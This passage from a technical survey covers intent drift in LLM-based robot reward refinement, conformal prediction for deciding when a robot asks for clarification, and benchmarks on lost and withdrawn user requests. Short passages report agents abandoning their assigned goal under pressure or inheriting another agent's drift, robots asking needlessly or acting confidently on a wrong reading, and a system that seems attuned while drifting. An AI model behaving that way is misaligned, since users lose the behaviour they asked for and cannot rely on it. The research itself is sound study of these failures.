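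Drift is defined without regard to fault, so a bad revision still counts as drift even if a vague comment from the user led the model to make it.

### How published definitions differ

Researchers use the word "drift" for several different movements. In Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, the user moves. The setting is a conversation in which a person queries a database. Liu, Lin and colleagues extract a set of commitments from each query, such as its filters and the columns it returns, and say that "user intent drift" has occurred when

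```
commitments before ⊄ commitments after
```

If the user asks for customers in Berlin and then adds "who ordered this year", there is no drift because the earlier commitments all still hold. If the user instead replaces Berlin with Hamburg, that counts as drift, although under the strict definition it is an ordinary change of mind.

The same test can help find drift between versions of a specification. If a condition in one version is missing from the next and the user never withdrew it, the revision has probably drifted. The test works best for subtask lists and for formulas made up of separate conditions. It works less well for reward code, where a revision can keep a term but shrink its weight until it has no effect.

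*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses "intent drift" for nearly the reverse situation, in which the user has changed their mind but the old request still influences the result. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, treats intent as a set of goals that the user edits by adding, deleting and replacing. The benchmark includes decoys, which are requests that the user later withdraws, but only those that would change the grade if obeyed. In the terms used here, a withdrawn request that still influences the result is a stale instruction, because the user's intent changed and the specification did not. It would count as drift if one version had dropped the request and a later revision brought it back.

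Drift-Bench++ covers misunderstandings at the start and changes of mind later. The simulated users don't fully announce these changes, and a question from the agent can trigger one. In such a round, the gap between the specification and the user's intent grows even though the specification hasn't changed, and the conversation may contain little sign of it.

Other definitions measure movement from a fixed starting point. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) defines "context drift" as a gradual divergence from behaviour consistent with the goal, and measures it against a strong language model that receives the original goal along with the conversation. In one experiment, the tested model was told to write in a formal academic tone, then asked to be more conversational and add personal anecdotes. A model that complied would count as drifting, but a real user who made those requests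 might have changed their mind. Dongre and colleagues also found that the divergence levelled off instead of growing without limit. This is compatible with the strict definition, which requires a revision to widen the gap but does not require the gap to keep widening.

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, measure "drift from origin" as the difference in meaning between a model's first output and its current one. This is useful for describing how much an output changes, but it doesn't measure whether the change was good for the user. A model that corrects its initial misreading would score higher on drift than one that repeats the misreading twelve times.

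*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) study another kind of drift, "goal drift", in which an agent stops pursuing the goal it was given even though the written goal stays the same. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, recent models that had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when they received the record of a weaker agent that had already strayed, they often continued in the same direction. Something similar could happen in refinement, because the model that revises a reward starts from the previous version.

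*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes drift as outputs depending less and less on the user's current message and more on the history of the conversation. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment of its own. Its definition is too broad for robot goals, because a correction from an earlier round should continue to constrain the robot. Reliance on history is a fault only when it preserves something the user no longer wants.

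### Four cases

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a reward from the Eureka search got the package to the target, but the humanoid threw it. The throw clearly departs from the intent, since the instruction asked for contact and a push. But the finished behaviour does not establish whether drift occurred, because a single bad reward written by hand can produce the same throw without any refinement. If the first reward already favoured throwing, the search failed to correct a misreading. If an early reward produced a clumsy push and a later one replaced it with an efficient throw, refinement caused the problem. Telling these cases apart would require comparing the versions from successive rounds.

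The definition is harder to apply when a revision surprises the user and they like the result. Suppose the user had pictured the robot pushing with its palms, a revision makes it use its forearms, and the user watches the video and prefers the forearms. If they had no earlier preference, the revision filled a blank in their intent and there was no drift. If they had wanted palms, the revision briefly widened the gap, and the user closed it by changing their mind. Nothing needs correcting in either case, but a measure that compares each version with the original instruction would still show a problem.

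Suppose the user approves ten small revisions, each raising the box's target speed by 10%. The speed climbs from 0.4 to about 1.04 metres per second, which the user would have refused at the start. If they wanted a slow push all along and didn't notice the increases, every revision was drift. If they came to want a faster push as they watched, the specification was following their intent. The approvals look the same in both cases. Showing the user the first and last versions side by side would help, because someone who is shocked by the difference probably never changed their mind.

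Even a sincere change of mind may be drift, because the system chose what the user saw. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's successive preferences should count when an AI system can influence them. Counting only the earliest may hold people to views they had good reason to abandon, but if only the latest count, a system can succeed by changing the person instead of its own behaviour. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find flaws in all eight. Under one of the more cautious standards, a course of action is acceptable only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. This would rule out the fast push if the user at the start would have preferred to leave the glassware where it was.

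Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Without the videos, the user would presumably still want a slow push, so the videos influenced them. But this would be true whether the user had merely grown used to the speed or had learned that it was harmless. The strict definition of drift doesn't distinguish between these cases, but a full account of whether refinement served the user would have to.

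The last case is code that matches the user's words but breaks an unspoken condition, as when a push at the right pace ends with a bump against the wall. If the first version would have done the same, the problem was there from the start and is not drift. But early versions often satisfy unspoken conditions by accident. A slow first version might stop softly because it is slow. When the user then asks for more speed, the new version may lose the soft stop, because it is specified in neither the instruction nor the code. That loss is drift caused by refinement, even though the new version follows every word the user said.

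### The argument that a human in the loop prevents drift

*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025) provides some evidence for the assumption that a person in the loop keeps drift small. Users asked a language model to revise robot plans, such as by adapting how the robot handled a jug to a smaller amount of water. Sometimes this took several requests, but users were satisfied with the result in most cases. Their satisfaction is only indirect evidence about drift, since users can be satisfied with a plan whose faults they haven't noticed.

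The assumption rests roughly on the argument that the system asks about anything it is unsure of and, between checks, works toward what the user would approve of. If a revision still goes wrong, the user sees the departure, recognises it as unwanted and says so, and the correction lasts. A departure should therefore persist only until the next check. This would limit drift to a single round rather than prevent it, and in one round a physical robot could break the glassware.

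The argument depends on five premises. Each only has to hold often enough that uncorrected departures don't accumulate. If one fails, another may compensate; for example, a user may notice that the search has been rewarding the wrong thing. Evidence against a premise therefore weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that drift will occur.

1. The system calls on the user when it is in doubt. Evidence against this would be systems that act on one reading of an instruction that people understand in several ways, or that ask about trivial matters and guess about important ones. Users may also run out of patience. In Drift-Bench++, questions use up a limited budget and rejected proposals cost even more, so an agent may have to act while it is still unsure.

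2. Feedback enters the next version, and earlier feedback stays in force until the user withdraws it. The premise fails if a correction from round two has disappeared by round five, or if a request continues to affect the result after the user has withdrawn it. One way to test this is to give a system the same final goal either all at once or through a series of revisions, as Zhang, Cao and colleagues do. Worse results after the revisions would count against the premise, provided that a conversation of the same length without revisions did not do similar damage.

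3. What the system optimises between the user's checks is what the user would judge. A search may train dozens of policies before anyone looks at one, and it will favour whatever raises its score. The premise would be false if the score kept rising while users liked the behaviour less, for example because a thrown box arrives sooner than a pushed one.

4. The user can see departures. Researchers could test this by planting a fault in a version and checking whether users approve it. The premise would also fail if the fault appeared only in runs that the user never watched, or in code that had not yet affected the robot's movement. Yao argues that a system can seem increasingly helpful and attuned to the user while it drifts, so a user's growing confidence is poor evidence that they would notice.

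5. The user knows what they want, well enough to say so when a version gets it wrong. An openly announced change of mind is compatible with this. It would count against the premise if users judged the same video differently depending on which videos they had seen before, or if they rejected exactly the change they had asked for. Zhang, Chao and colleagues criticise a closely related assumption in existing benchmarks, which they call "oracle communication": that users always convey a fixed intent accurately and sufficiently.

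## Ambiguous instructions and when the robot should ask

The argument that a human in the loop prevents drift assumes that the system asks the user when it is uncertain. Suppose the user asks the humanoid to push the package "over to the door". They want it against the wall next to the door, but the instruction could also mean right in front of the door, where the package would block the way. A reward function needs target coordinates, so the language model has to pick a spot or ask. It picks a spot because the usual refinement cycle has no step for asking.

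The model starts the next round from that code, and the target stays where it is unless the user objects. The user may not object for a while, because early policies tend to stumble or lose the box long before it gets near the door. The user comments on the stumbling, and the model adjusts the weights and the pace for a route to the wrong spot. The model also interprets later comments relative to the current version, so "a bit further left" would shift the wrong target instead of replacing it. The guess can survive every revision, as did the target speed that the model invented in one ICPL search. The guess starts as a misreading, but it can lead to drift, for instance when a comment that made sense for the intended spot makes things worse at the wrong one.

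One question in the first round would avoid all this. But a robot that asked about every detail would be of little use, so the system needs a rule for when to ask.

### A threshold for asking

The best-known rule of this kind is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed for robots that plan with a language model. In one of their examples, the user tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works as follows:

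1. The language model receives the instruction, a written description of the scene and a few examples. It proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D.
2. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
3. The model has to choose a letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.
4. The system keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
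5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user to choose among them.

The letters put all options on an equal footing, since the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. The threshold is needed because language models are often confident and wrong. To set it, Ren and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that works from a set of calibration cases for which people have recorded the correct option. For N calibration cases and an acceptable error rate ε, the calculation is

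```
error score = 1 − confidence in the correct option
k           = (N + 1)·(1 − ε), rounded up
q           = the k-th smallest error score
keep every option with confidence ≥ 1 − q
```

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest error score. If that score is 0.7, the system keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.3. Suppose the model's top three options for a new instruction have confidences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.15. Two meet the threshold, so the robot asks. If the confidences were 0.75, 0.15 and 0.05, only the first would meet the threshold, and the robot would act without asking.

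The rule works because, if a new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case its error score is at most q and the correct option passes the threshold. This argument does not require the model's confidences to be accurate. A poor model produces high error scores, which lower the threshold, so the robot asks more questions.

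The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With any particular set of 99 cases, the true rate would usually be between 84% and 95%. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and make the threshold slightly stricter, so that the calibration set they draw has a 99% chance of meeting the target.

In the experiments, the success rates came out close to the targets. A real robot arm had to sort toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the language model knew. With a target of 75%, the robot chose the right plan in 76% of 50 trials and completed the task in 74%. Without any help, the figures were 41% and 38%. With a target of 85%, a mobile robot in an office kitchen chose the right plan in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of the tasks; the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not its execution.

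The robots had to ask for help often, the arm in 92% of trials and the kitchen robot in 67%. A simpler rule, which adds options until their confidences reach a fixed total, needed even more questions for the same share of correct plans. When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% but the share of cases in which the robot asked for help rose to 86%.

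### Needless questions and misplaced certainty

A high rate of questions would be fine if all the instructions were ambiguous, so *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) counts two errors separately. A robot "over-asks" when it asks about a clear instruction, and it "oversteps" when it is sure of one option and wrong. The paper also points out that a robot can ask the wrong question. If the user wants a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite or an apple, it is right to ask but should not include the apple.

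Their own method gives the model worked examples of how to reason about uncertainty. For each of 400 training tasks, people mark the valid options and a language model explains why they are valid. For a new instruction, the system finds the three most similar tasks and adds their explanations to the context. The model then reasons about the new task in the same way before it either names the valid options directly or supplies confidences for conformal prediction.

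The table shows results on 200 safety-focused household tasks, all using GPT-4 Turbo. Success means the correct option was among those the system kept. The two methods with a threshold had a target success rate of 85%.

| Method | Success | Asked | Asked, among clear instructions | Wrong, among cases where it was sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning with a threshold | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
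| Introspective planning, direct answer | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0% | 3.8% |

The last column matters most for drift because the user has less chance to notice a misreading when the robot doesn't ask. KnowNo came within half a point of its target but was still wrong in about a third of the cases where it didn't ask. The guarantee covers the average over all cases, so a robot that asks most of the time can meet it even if it does badly when it acts without asking.

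The direct answer did better on every measure of error than the version with a guarantee. One reason may be that the confidences have to add up to one. If Coke and Sprite are equally good answers, neither can get much more than half, so the threshold has to be low enough to include both. That threshold then also lets in irrelevant options when the instruction is clear. Liang and colleagues say a weakness of their method is that it assumes only one option can be right. But the direct answer offers no protection if the robot meets tasks unlike those in its 400 examples, and the user would have no warning that the error rate had risen.

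### What the guarantee assumes

Conformal prediction requires the calibration cases and new cases to be independent draws from the same source, so a threshold calibrated on requests to tidy a kitchen does not carry over to requests to push fragile packages.

The right option also has to be on the list. If it isn't, option E lets the user supply it, but only if the model gives E enough probability to pass the threshold. For the package with the glassware, the model might propose pushing it to the left or the right of the door, with the palms or the forearms, and give one of these a high probability. The options don't differ in how hard the package lands, so the robot won't ask about that. The people who label the calibration cases have the same difficulty. If they mark "push the package to the left of the door" as correct, the model gets credit for a plan that could break the glasses. KnowNo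 can detect uncertainty between readings that the model generates, but many unspoken conditions don't appear in any of them.

Finally, the user has to answer correctly, and the written description of the scene has to contain everything relevant. If the description doesn't mention what the bowls are made of, the model has no reason to ask about the metal one.

### Whether a long conversation meets these assumptions

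Refinement takes many rounds, and errors add up. If each round had a 90% chance of keeping the right option, and the rounds were independent, all ten rounds would keep it only about 35% of the time. A 90% chance of keeping it through all ten would require about 99% per round. With 99 calibration cases, q would then be the highest error score among them. If the model had given the correct answer in that case a confidence of 0.05, the robot would ask whenever a second option reached 0.05, which would be most of the time.

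Ren and colleagues handle tasks with several steps more elegantly, by treating the whole sequence as a single case and scoring it by the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct option at any step. The guarantee then applies to the sequence, even though each step depends on the previous ones. The food-sorting results come from this version. But longer sequences have more chances of a low score, so the threshold still falls and the robot asks more questions.

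A conversation about a reward also differs from these sequences because "slower" or "not like that" refers to a video the user has just watched, so calibration on opening instructions would not cover such feedback. Someone would have to record complete conversations and label the right revision in every round. If each session lasted two to three days, as in the ICPL trial, 400 calibration cases would take more than two years of sessions. Every earlier step in the method's calibration sequences is correct, so after one silent mistake the robot is in a situation that the calibration data do not contain, and the guarantee does not cover the rounds that follow. Each case also has a fixed goal, so the guarantee does not cover a user who changes their mind.

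The first premise therefore seems reasonably safe for a single instruction in a familiar setting, if the doubt is about something the model has listed. No one has shown that it holds over a long refinement, and it does not follow from the mathematics of KnowNo.

### One symbol at a time

There are far too many possible temporal-logic formulas to list in a multiple-choice question, but a system can build a formula one symbol at a time. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to each choice of symbol. The system asks a language model the same question several times and uses the share of matching answers as the confidence, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

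In one example, the instruction is to pick up a red box and place it in storage, and the model gives five answers for the next symbol. The system discards one because it breaks the formatting rules. Two of the others are "red box", one is "red package" and one is "green bottle". The system treats "red package" as another name for the red box, so the box has 75% of the remaining answers and the bottle has 25%. If both pass the threshold, a second language model answers the same question, and the system keeps only the options that pass with both models. The user has to choose between options only if more than one is left.

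Sundarsingh and colleagues report success rates of up to 99% on new instructions, with a user intervention rate of 0.378%. Adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help at least once from 36.5% to 4%. Comparing two models' answers is a good way to settle doubts about language, such as whether "until" or "eventually" fits the sentence, but it would be a poor way to settle where the user wants the package, because both models could pick the same wrong side of the door.

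The guarantee also covers only whether the formula is equivalent to the instruction, which may leave out part of what the user intends. A perfect translation of "move the package to the door" would contain no limit on speed, even if the user wanted one. As with KnowNo, the guarantee depends on the user choosing correctly when the system asks. People often misjudged the formulas about capture the flag, so most users would probably need to see the options in plain language.

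### Asking, looking or learning

A robot may hesitate because it is unsure what the user wants or because it lacks the skill to do it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) separates these two cases. The robot samples ten possible action sequences from its policy. A learned model of the world predicts how each would turn out, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words. Conformal prediction then narrows down a list of these descriptions plus "none of the above". If one outcome remains, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls and learns from the correction.

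The vision-language model also has to list possible intentions before it rates the outcomes. Suppose the user asks for a block to go into the hole on their dominant-hand side, and all ten sequences put it on the right. A model that looks only at the outcomes will tend to pick the right-hand hole, but one that first lists the possibility that the user might be left-handed will leave some probability for "none of the above".

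Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 cases and tested it on 40, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. In one task, the robot had to put a cup into one of two bins. A version that never asked questions succeeded in 80% of clear cases and 50% of ambiguous ones. With questions, the rates were 85% and 65%, and after learning from corrections they were 90% and 80%. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the gain from asking in ambiguous cases is only three trials. The test instructions came from the same list of sentences as the calibration instructions, which meets the method's mathematical assumptions but doesn't show how well the system would handle a user's own wording.

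The design could itself cause drift, because after the user answers, the model writes a summary that replaces the original instruction. If the user asked for the cup to go "carefully into a bin" and then answered "the left one", the summary might specify the left bin but omit "carefully", a condition the user had already stated.

Sometimes the robot can find the answer by itself. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) mounted a camera on a robot arm and let a vision-language model choose whether to move the camera, ask the user or select an object. They compared this with three methods that kept the camera still. One picked an object without asking, and the other two asked questions. They ran each of the four methods once on the same nine tabletop scenes, for 36 trials in total.

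In seven scenes, the object the user wanted was already in view, and the two methods that asked questions found it, as did the robot that moved its camera. Moving the camera still helped in these scenes because the robot could often read a label instead of asking the user. In the other two scenes, the object was out of view, and only the robot that moved its camera found it. This is a physical version of the missing-option problem, since a question about the visible objects cannot lead to one the robot has not seen. Asking is also no use if the system ignores the answer. In another trial, the user named the medicine they wanted, and one of the fixed-camera methods repeated its question about what the package looked like.

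### Questions that people can answer

KnowNo determines when to ask but gives little thought to whether the question is easy. For Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, this matters because a confusing question invites a wrong answer. Their system asks about one visible feature at a time and picks the feature with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty:

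```
gain(feature) = uncertainty before asking − expected uncertainty after the answer
```

If the user wants one of four books and each is equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. Suppose two books are red, one is orange and one is white. If the robot asks about colour, half the time the answer will be red, which leaves two books and 1 bit of uncertainty. Any other answer identifies the book. The remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits on average, so the question gains 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. If all four are paperbacks, a question about material gains nothing.

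When two features tie, the system chooses the one that people find easier to recall. To rank the features, Terashima and colleagues had 1,200 people look at pictures of everyday objects, close them and say which features they remembered. People generally recalled text and colour best, and size worst for every type of object. In a test based on 120 scenes, a single question from this system led to the right object in 88.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% when a vision-language model could ask any question and 73.7% when the model itself chose one feature to ask about. People also ranked the system's questions as the easiest to answer.

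The experiment doesn't test information gain without the ranking, so the ranking's contribution is unclear. It also assumes that the robot has detected every object correctly, and it allows only one question. The approach suits questions about which object the user means much better than questions about how to perform an action, because a gentle push has no colour or label and the user may not know the alternatives.

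### A vague goal in small decisions

People with only a rough idea of what they want may do better with a series of small choices. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tested this on requirements for websites. The system breaks a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a tree of topics. For each topic, it asks the user to select or rank a few options, and the user can answer that they don't care or don't know. It adds a summary of the answers to a running list of preferences and uses them to revise the rest of the tree.

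In 37 test cases, a language model played the user and had access to a detailed target document. The scores show what share of the requirements in that document the system's final document met:

| Language model | No questions | Free dialogue | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

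Zhou and colleagues highlight a 54% improvement over free dialogue with Gemini. The improvement over asking no questions is 19% for the same model. With two of the three models, free dialogue did worse than asking no questions, so more contact with the user doesn't automatically bring a specification closer to what the user meant.

For a robot, the small decisions might be whether to use palms or forearms, and whether to push harder or stop if the box sticks. Asking about these could bring out conditions that the user would never have thought to mention, which KnowNo cannot do. But the simulated user always had a target document to consult, whereas a real user may have no opinion about forearms and pick an answer at random. The only test with a real person covered one user and ten cases, and the scores rose as the user answered more questions. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the accumulated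 preferences may amplify early misunderstandings. A random answer about forearms would shape every later question, much like a silent guess in round one, but it would be recorded as the user's choice.

### The cost of too many questions

A robot should ask about an ambiguous instruction when guessing would waste more time, on average, than the user would spend answering. Suppose the model's reading has a 90% chance of being right, and a wrong one would waste eight hours of training. Guessing then wastes 48 minutes on average, while the user can answer a question in one minute. If the robot is fetching a drink and a mistake would waste two minutes, guessing loses only 12 seconds on average, so the robot shouldn't ask. By this standard, systems that train a new policy in every round should ask far more questions than they do, at least before the first run.

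Conformal prediction doesn't distinguish minor errors from dangerous ones. In the calibration set, bringing Sprite instead of Coke counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. A designer could calibrate separately for dangerous tasks and let the robot ask more questions during them, but would need enough calibration cases for each group.

Needless questions take up the user's time and may also make the answers less reliable. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to avoid questions that users answered with "don't care", and the conversations became shorter while the scores rose slightly. This suggests that systems can drop many questions without performing worse. A user who has answered a dozen needless questions may well start to pick the first option without reading the rest. The system would record those answers as the user's wishes and, under KnowNo's assumptions, treat them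 all as correct.

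## Lost requests and withdrawn requests that still affect the result

Once the user has answered a question or commented on a video, that feedback has to reach the next version and stay in force until they withdraw it. This can go wrong in two ways. Suppose the user asks the humanoid to keep both hands on the package and to go slowly. Later they take the glasses out of the box and say that it no longer needs to go slowly. If the next policy lets go of the package, the system has lost a request that still holds. If the robot still creeps along, the system is following a stale instruction. With A for the requests that still hold, W for those the user has withdrawn and S for those the specification reflects,

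```
lost requests      = A \ S    still wanted, but missing
stale instructions = W ∩ S    no longer wanted, but present
```

Fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. If the system sends the model every past comment, it is less likely to lose requests, but it also repeats the ones the user has withdrawn. If it sends only the latest comment, few withdrawn requests still affect the result, but many requests the user still wants are lost.

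The basic refinement cycle tends to lose earlier requests because it passes on only the latest response. A comment from three rounds ago affects later rounds only to the extent that the code still reflects it.

### Requests that get lost

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds over later turns that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The user never took anything back, so withdrawn instructions could not have affected the results.

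Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the models received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole. The models kept about 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces in a single message, so splitting the instruction does not alone explain the drop. The best runs suffered relatively little, but results became much less predictable, with the best and worst runs for the same instruction about 50 points apart on a 100-point scale. If this carries over to robots, the same series of comments could succeed on one attempt and fail on another.

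Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to models answering too early. A model that lacks information fills the gaps with assumptions, then builds on its own answer when the missing facts arrive. On the code and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Reward refinement forces an early answer because the user can't comment on a video until the model has written a complete reward. The models also gave the most weight to the first and last turns, so they were most likely to lose requests from the middle of a conversation.

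Repeating the requests helped only in part. GPT-4o scored 93.0 when given the whole instruction at once and 59.1 when given it in pieces. The score rose to 65.3 when the simulated user restated everything so far in every turn, and to 76.6 when the user restated everything once, at the end. That final message contained all the information the model needed, so the earlier conversation, including the model's own failed attempts, must have lowered the score. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to have the model consolidate their requests and then take the result to a new conversation. With a robot, this would mean discarding the previous code and whatever the earlier rounds got right.

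Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when a user reveals a problem over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) used school maths problems from the same source as the 2025 experiment. GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of them when it received everything at once and 96.0% when the user revealed details in two later turns. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7%, though the comparison is rough because those conversations revealed the problem in smaller pieces. On a task that required long searches through documents, GPT-5.5 still fell from 65% to 46%. A refinement session may be more like the search task than the maths, because it puts a lot of code and statistics between one comment and the next.

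Researchers also disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough, and that the problem arises in the interaction, from a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. On that view, better models alone would not solve the problem.

Javaji and colleagues ran 12-turn conversations in which the original request dropped out of the context after the first turn. From then on, the model received only its previous output and a short instruction, such as to improve it. On data-science code, the stronger models did best on the first turn, with pass rates of up to 90%, and often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Under vague prompts, one model's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. Part of the drop in pass rates probably reflects the tests, which require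 code that fits into a particular program, because the model no longer had a description of that program after the first turn. But losing a request does harm in this same way, since the model can't respect a condition it no longer has.

The maths results improved instead. Averaged over all prompts, the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 6.9% to 40.5% over the 12 turns. It reached about 82% when each turn asked for more detail on every step. One reason may be that a worked solution tends to restate enough of the problem to keep it from being lost.

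Reward code is closer to the data-science code. It can preserve "go slowly" as a target of 0.2 metres per second, but not the reason for it. Most robot systems repeat the original instruction in every round, so they should avoid the worst of the collapse. The user's later comments can still be lost unless the system stores them too.

### Requests that outlive their withdrawal

IntentFlux, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark in which users add, delete and replace goals, tests whether models stop following requests that no longer hold. Each conversation ends at a task that already has an automatic grader, so that grader can mark the final answer. Earlier requests include "variants", which are values the user later replaces, such as a different programming language, and "decoys", which are extra constraints the user later withdraws. In the package task, "by the window" would be a variant if the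 user later said "by the door", and "go slowly" would be a decoy if the user later withdrew it.

A language model plays the user and works through the planned edits, switching back and forth between goals. At the end, it asks for the answer without restating what it wants. The easy, medium and hard conditions allow up to 1, 3 and 5 variants per goal, and the same numbers of decoys per conversation. In a calibration run on 627 tasks, conversations averaged 13 turns in the easy condition and 37 in the hard one.

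The main test has 125 tasks, including coding, maths, database queries and calls to software tools. The table shows the share each model solved completely, first when it received the final goals directly and then when the goals changed during a conversation.

| Model | Direct | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
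| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 74 tasks directly and 23 after the hard conversations. The direct scores look low partly because 42 of the tasks ask for a caption or a summary, which almost never gets full marks. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full marks on one. So the models solved most of the other tasks when the goals were clear from the start.

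Zhang and colleagues tested whether a long conversation could do this damage even if nobody changed their mind. They gave Qwen3.5-122B the final goals in the first turn, then filled the conversation with messages confirming that nothing had changed. On a score that includes partial credit, the model reached 0.778 in a single turn, 0.734 in the padded conversation and 0.469 in an equally long conversation with revisions. Length therefore explains little of the overall loss. In maths, however, padding alone lowered the score from 0.952 to 0.667, exactly as much as the revisions did. The model seems to have committed to an answer too early.

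However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of stale instructions. In the padded conversation, the model receives all the goals at once, while in the other it also has to assemble them from many turns. The 0.265 gap may therefore include a good deal of ordinary forgetting. Zhang and colleagues inspected the transcripts and found that models often correctly left out goals the user had deleted. In tasks that involved calling software tools, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong place, as if the user had changed the package's destination and the robot had changed its starting point instead. On the calibration tasks of this type, scores even rose slightly as the number of variants and decoys increased.

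Tack and colleagues separated changes of detail from changes of task more clearly. When the user only changed two details, GPT-5.5 solved 97.0% of the maths problems instead of 99.0%, and 77% of the database queries instead of 80%. When the user twice moved on to a related task and some earlier details still applied, it solved only 87.5% of the maths problems and 65% of the queries. A robot would face this if the user said "now bring the empty box back" and still expected it to keep both hands on the box. Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. Its answers were right in 96% of cases after two changed details and in 82% after two changes of task.

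A clearly announced correction in a short conversation therefore probably does little harm. IntentFlux is harder, with many more turns, interleaved edits, and constraints that appear and then disappear. A session on a robot's reward would rarely run to 37 turns, but users may withdraw a request in passing, or not mention that the glasses are gone because they assume the model will detect it.

Both experiments used simulated users, and none of the tasks involved a robot. The simulated users followed a script and did not complain when an intermediate answer ignored something they had said. A real user who sees the humanoid still moving slowly can repeat the request, though this requires another training run. The results therefore show how well a model retains feedback when nobody points out what it has missed.

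### Why a summary was not enough

An obvious remedy is to condense a long conversation before the model answers. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing systems that do this, using Qwen3.5-122B and the medium condition. The model scored 0.367 without either system, 0.354 with the one that keeps a running summary, and 0.392 with the one that compresses the history in two stages.

A summary may not settle which requests still apply. "The user wanted a slow push and later said that speed doesn't matter" is accurate, but the model still has to work out the consequences while writing the code. A summary can also preserve conclusions that rested on a withdrawn request. If the model shortened the robot's stride because the push had to be slow, the summary may still include "short stride" without linking it to that request.

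The paper's remedy, StateForge, keeps an explicit list of active requirements. After each turn, a language model called the tracker updates the list and distinguishes what the user said from what the model inferred. When the user withdraws a request, the tracker deletes it along with any conclusions that depended on it. The model that writes the answer still receives the full conversation, with the list placed immediately before the user's latest message. A final check compares the answer with the required format and can trigger a new attempt.

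StateForge raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467, a gain of 0.10 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.17. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the true list of final goals instead, the score was 0.549, compared with the 0.778 that the model reached in a single turn. The tracker's list closed about a quarter of the gap, and even a perfect list closed less than half. The old conversation was still in the context and apparently kept influencing the answer. Tack and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5.5. After the task changed, restating the user's full intent in every turn raised the model's accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single complete request.

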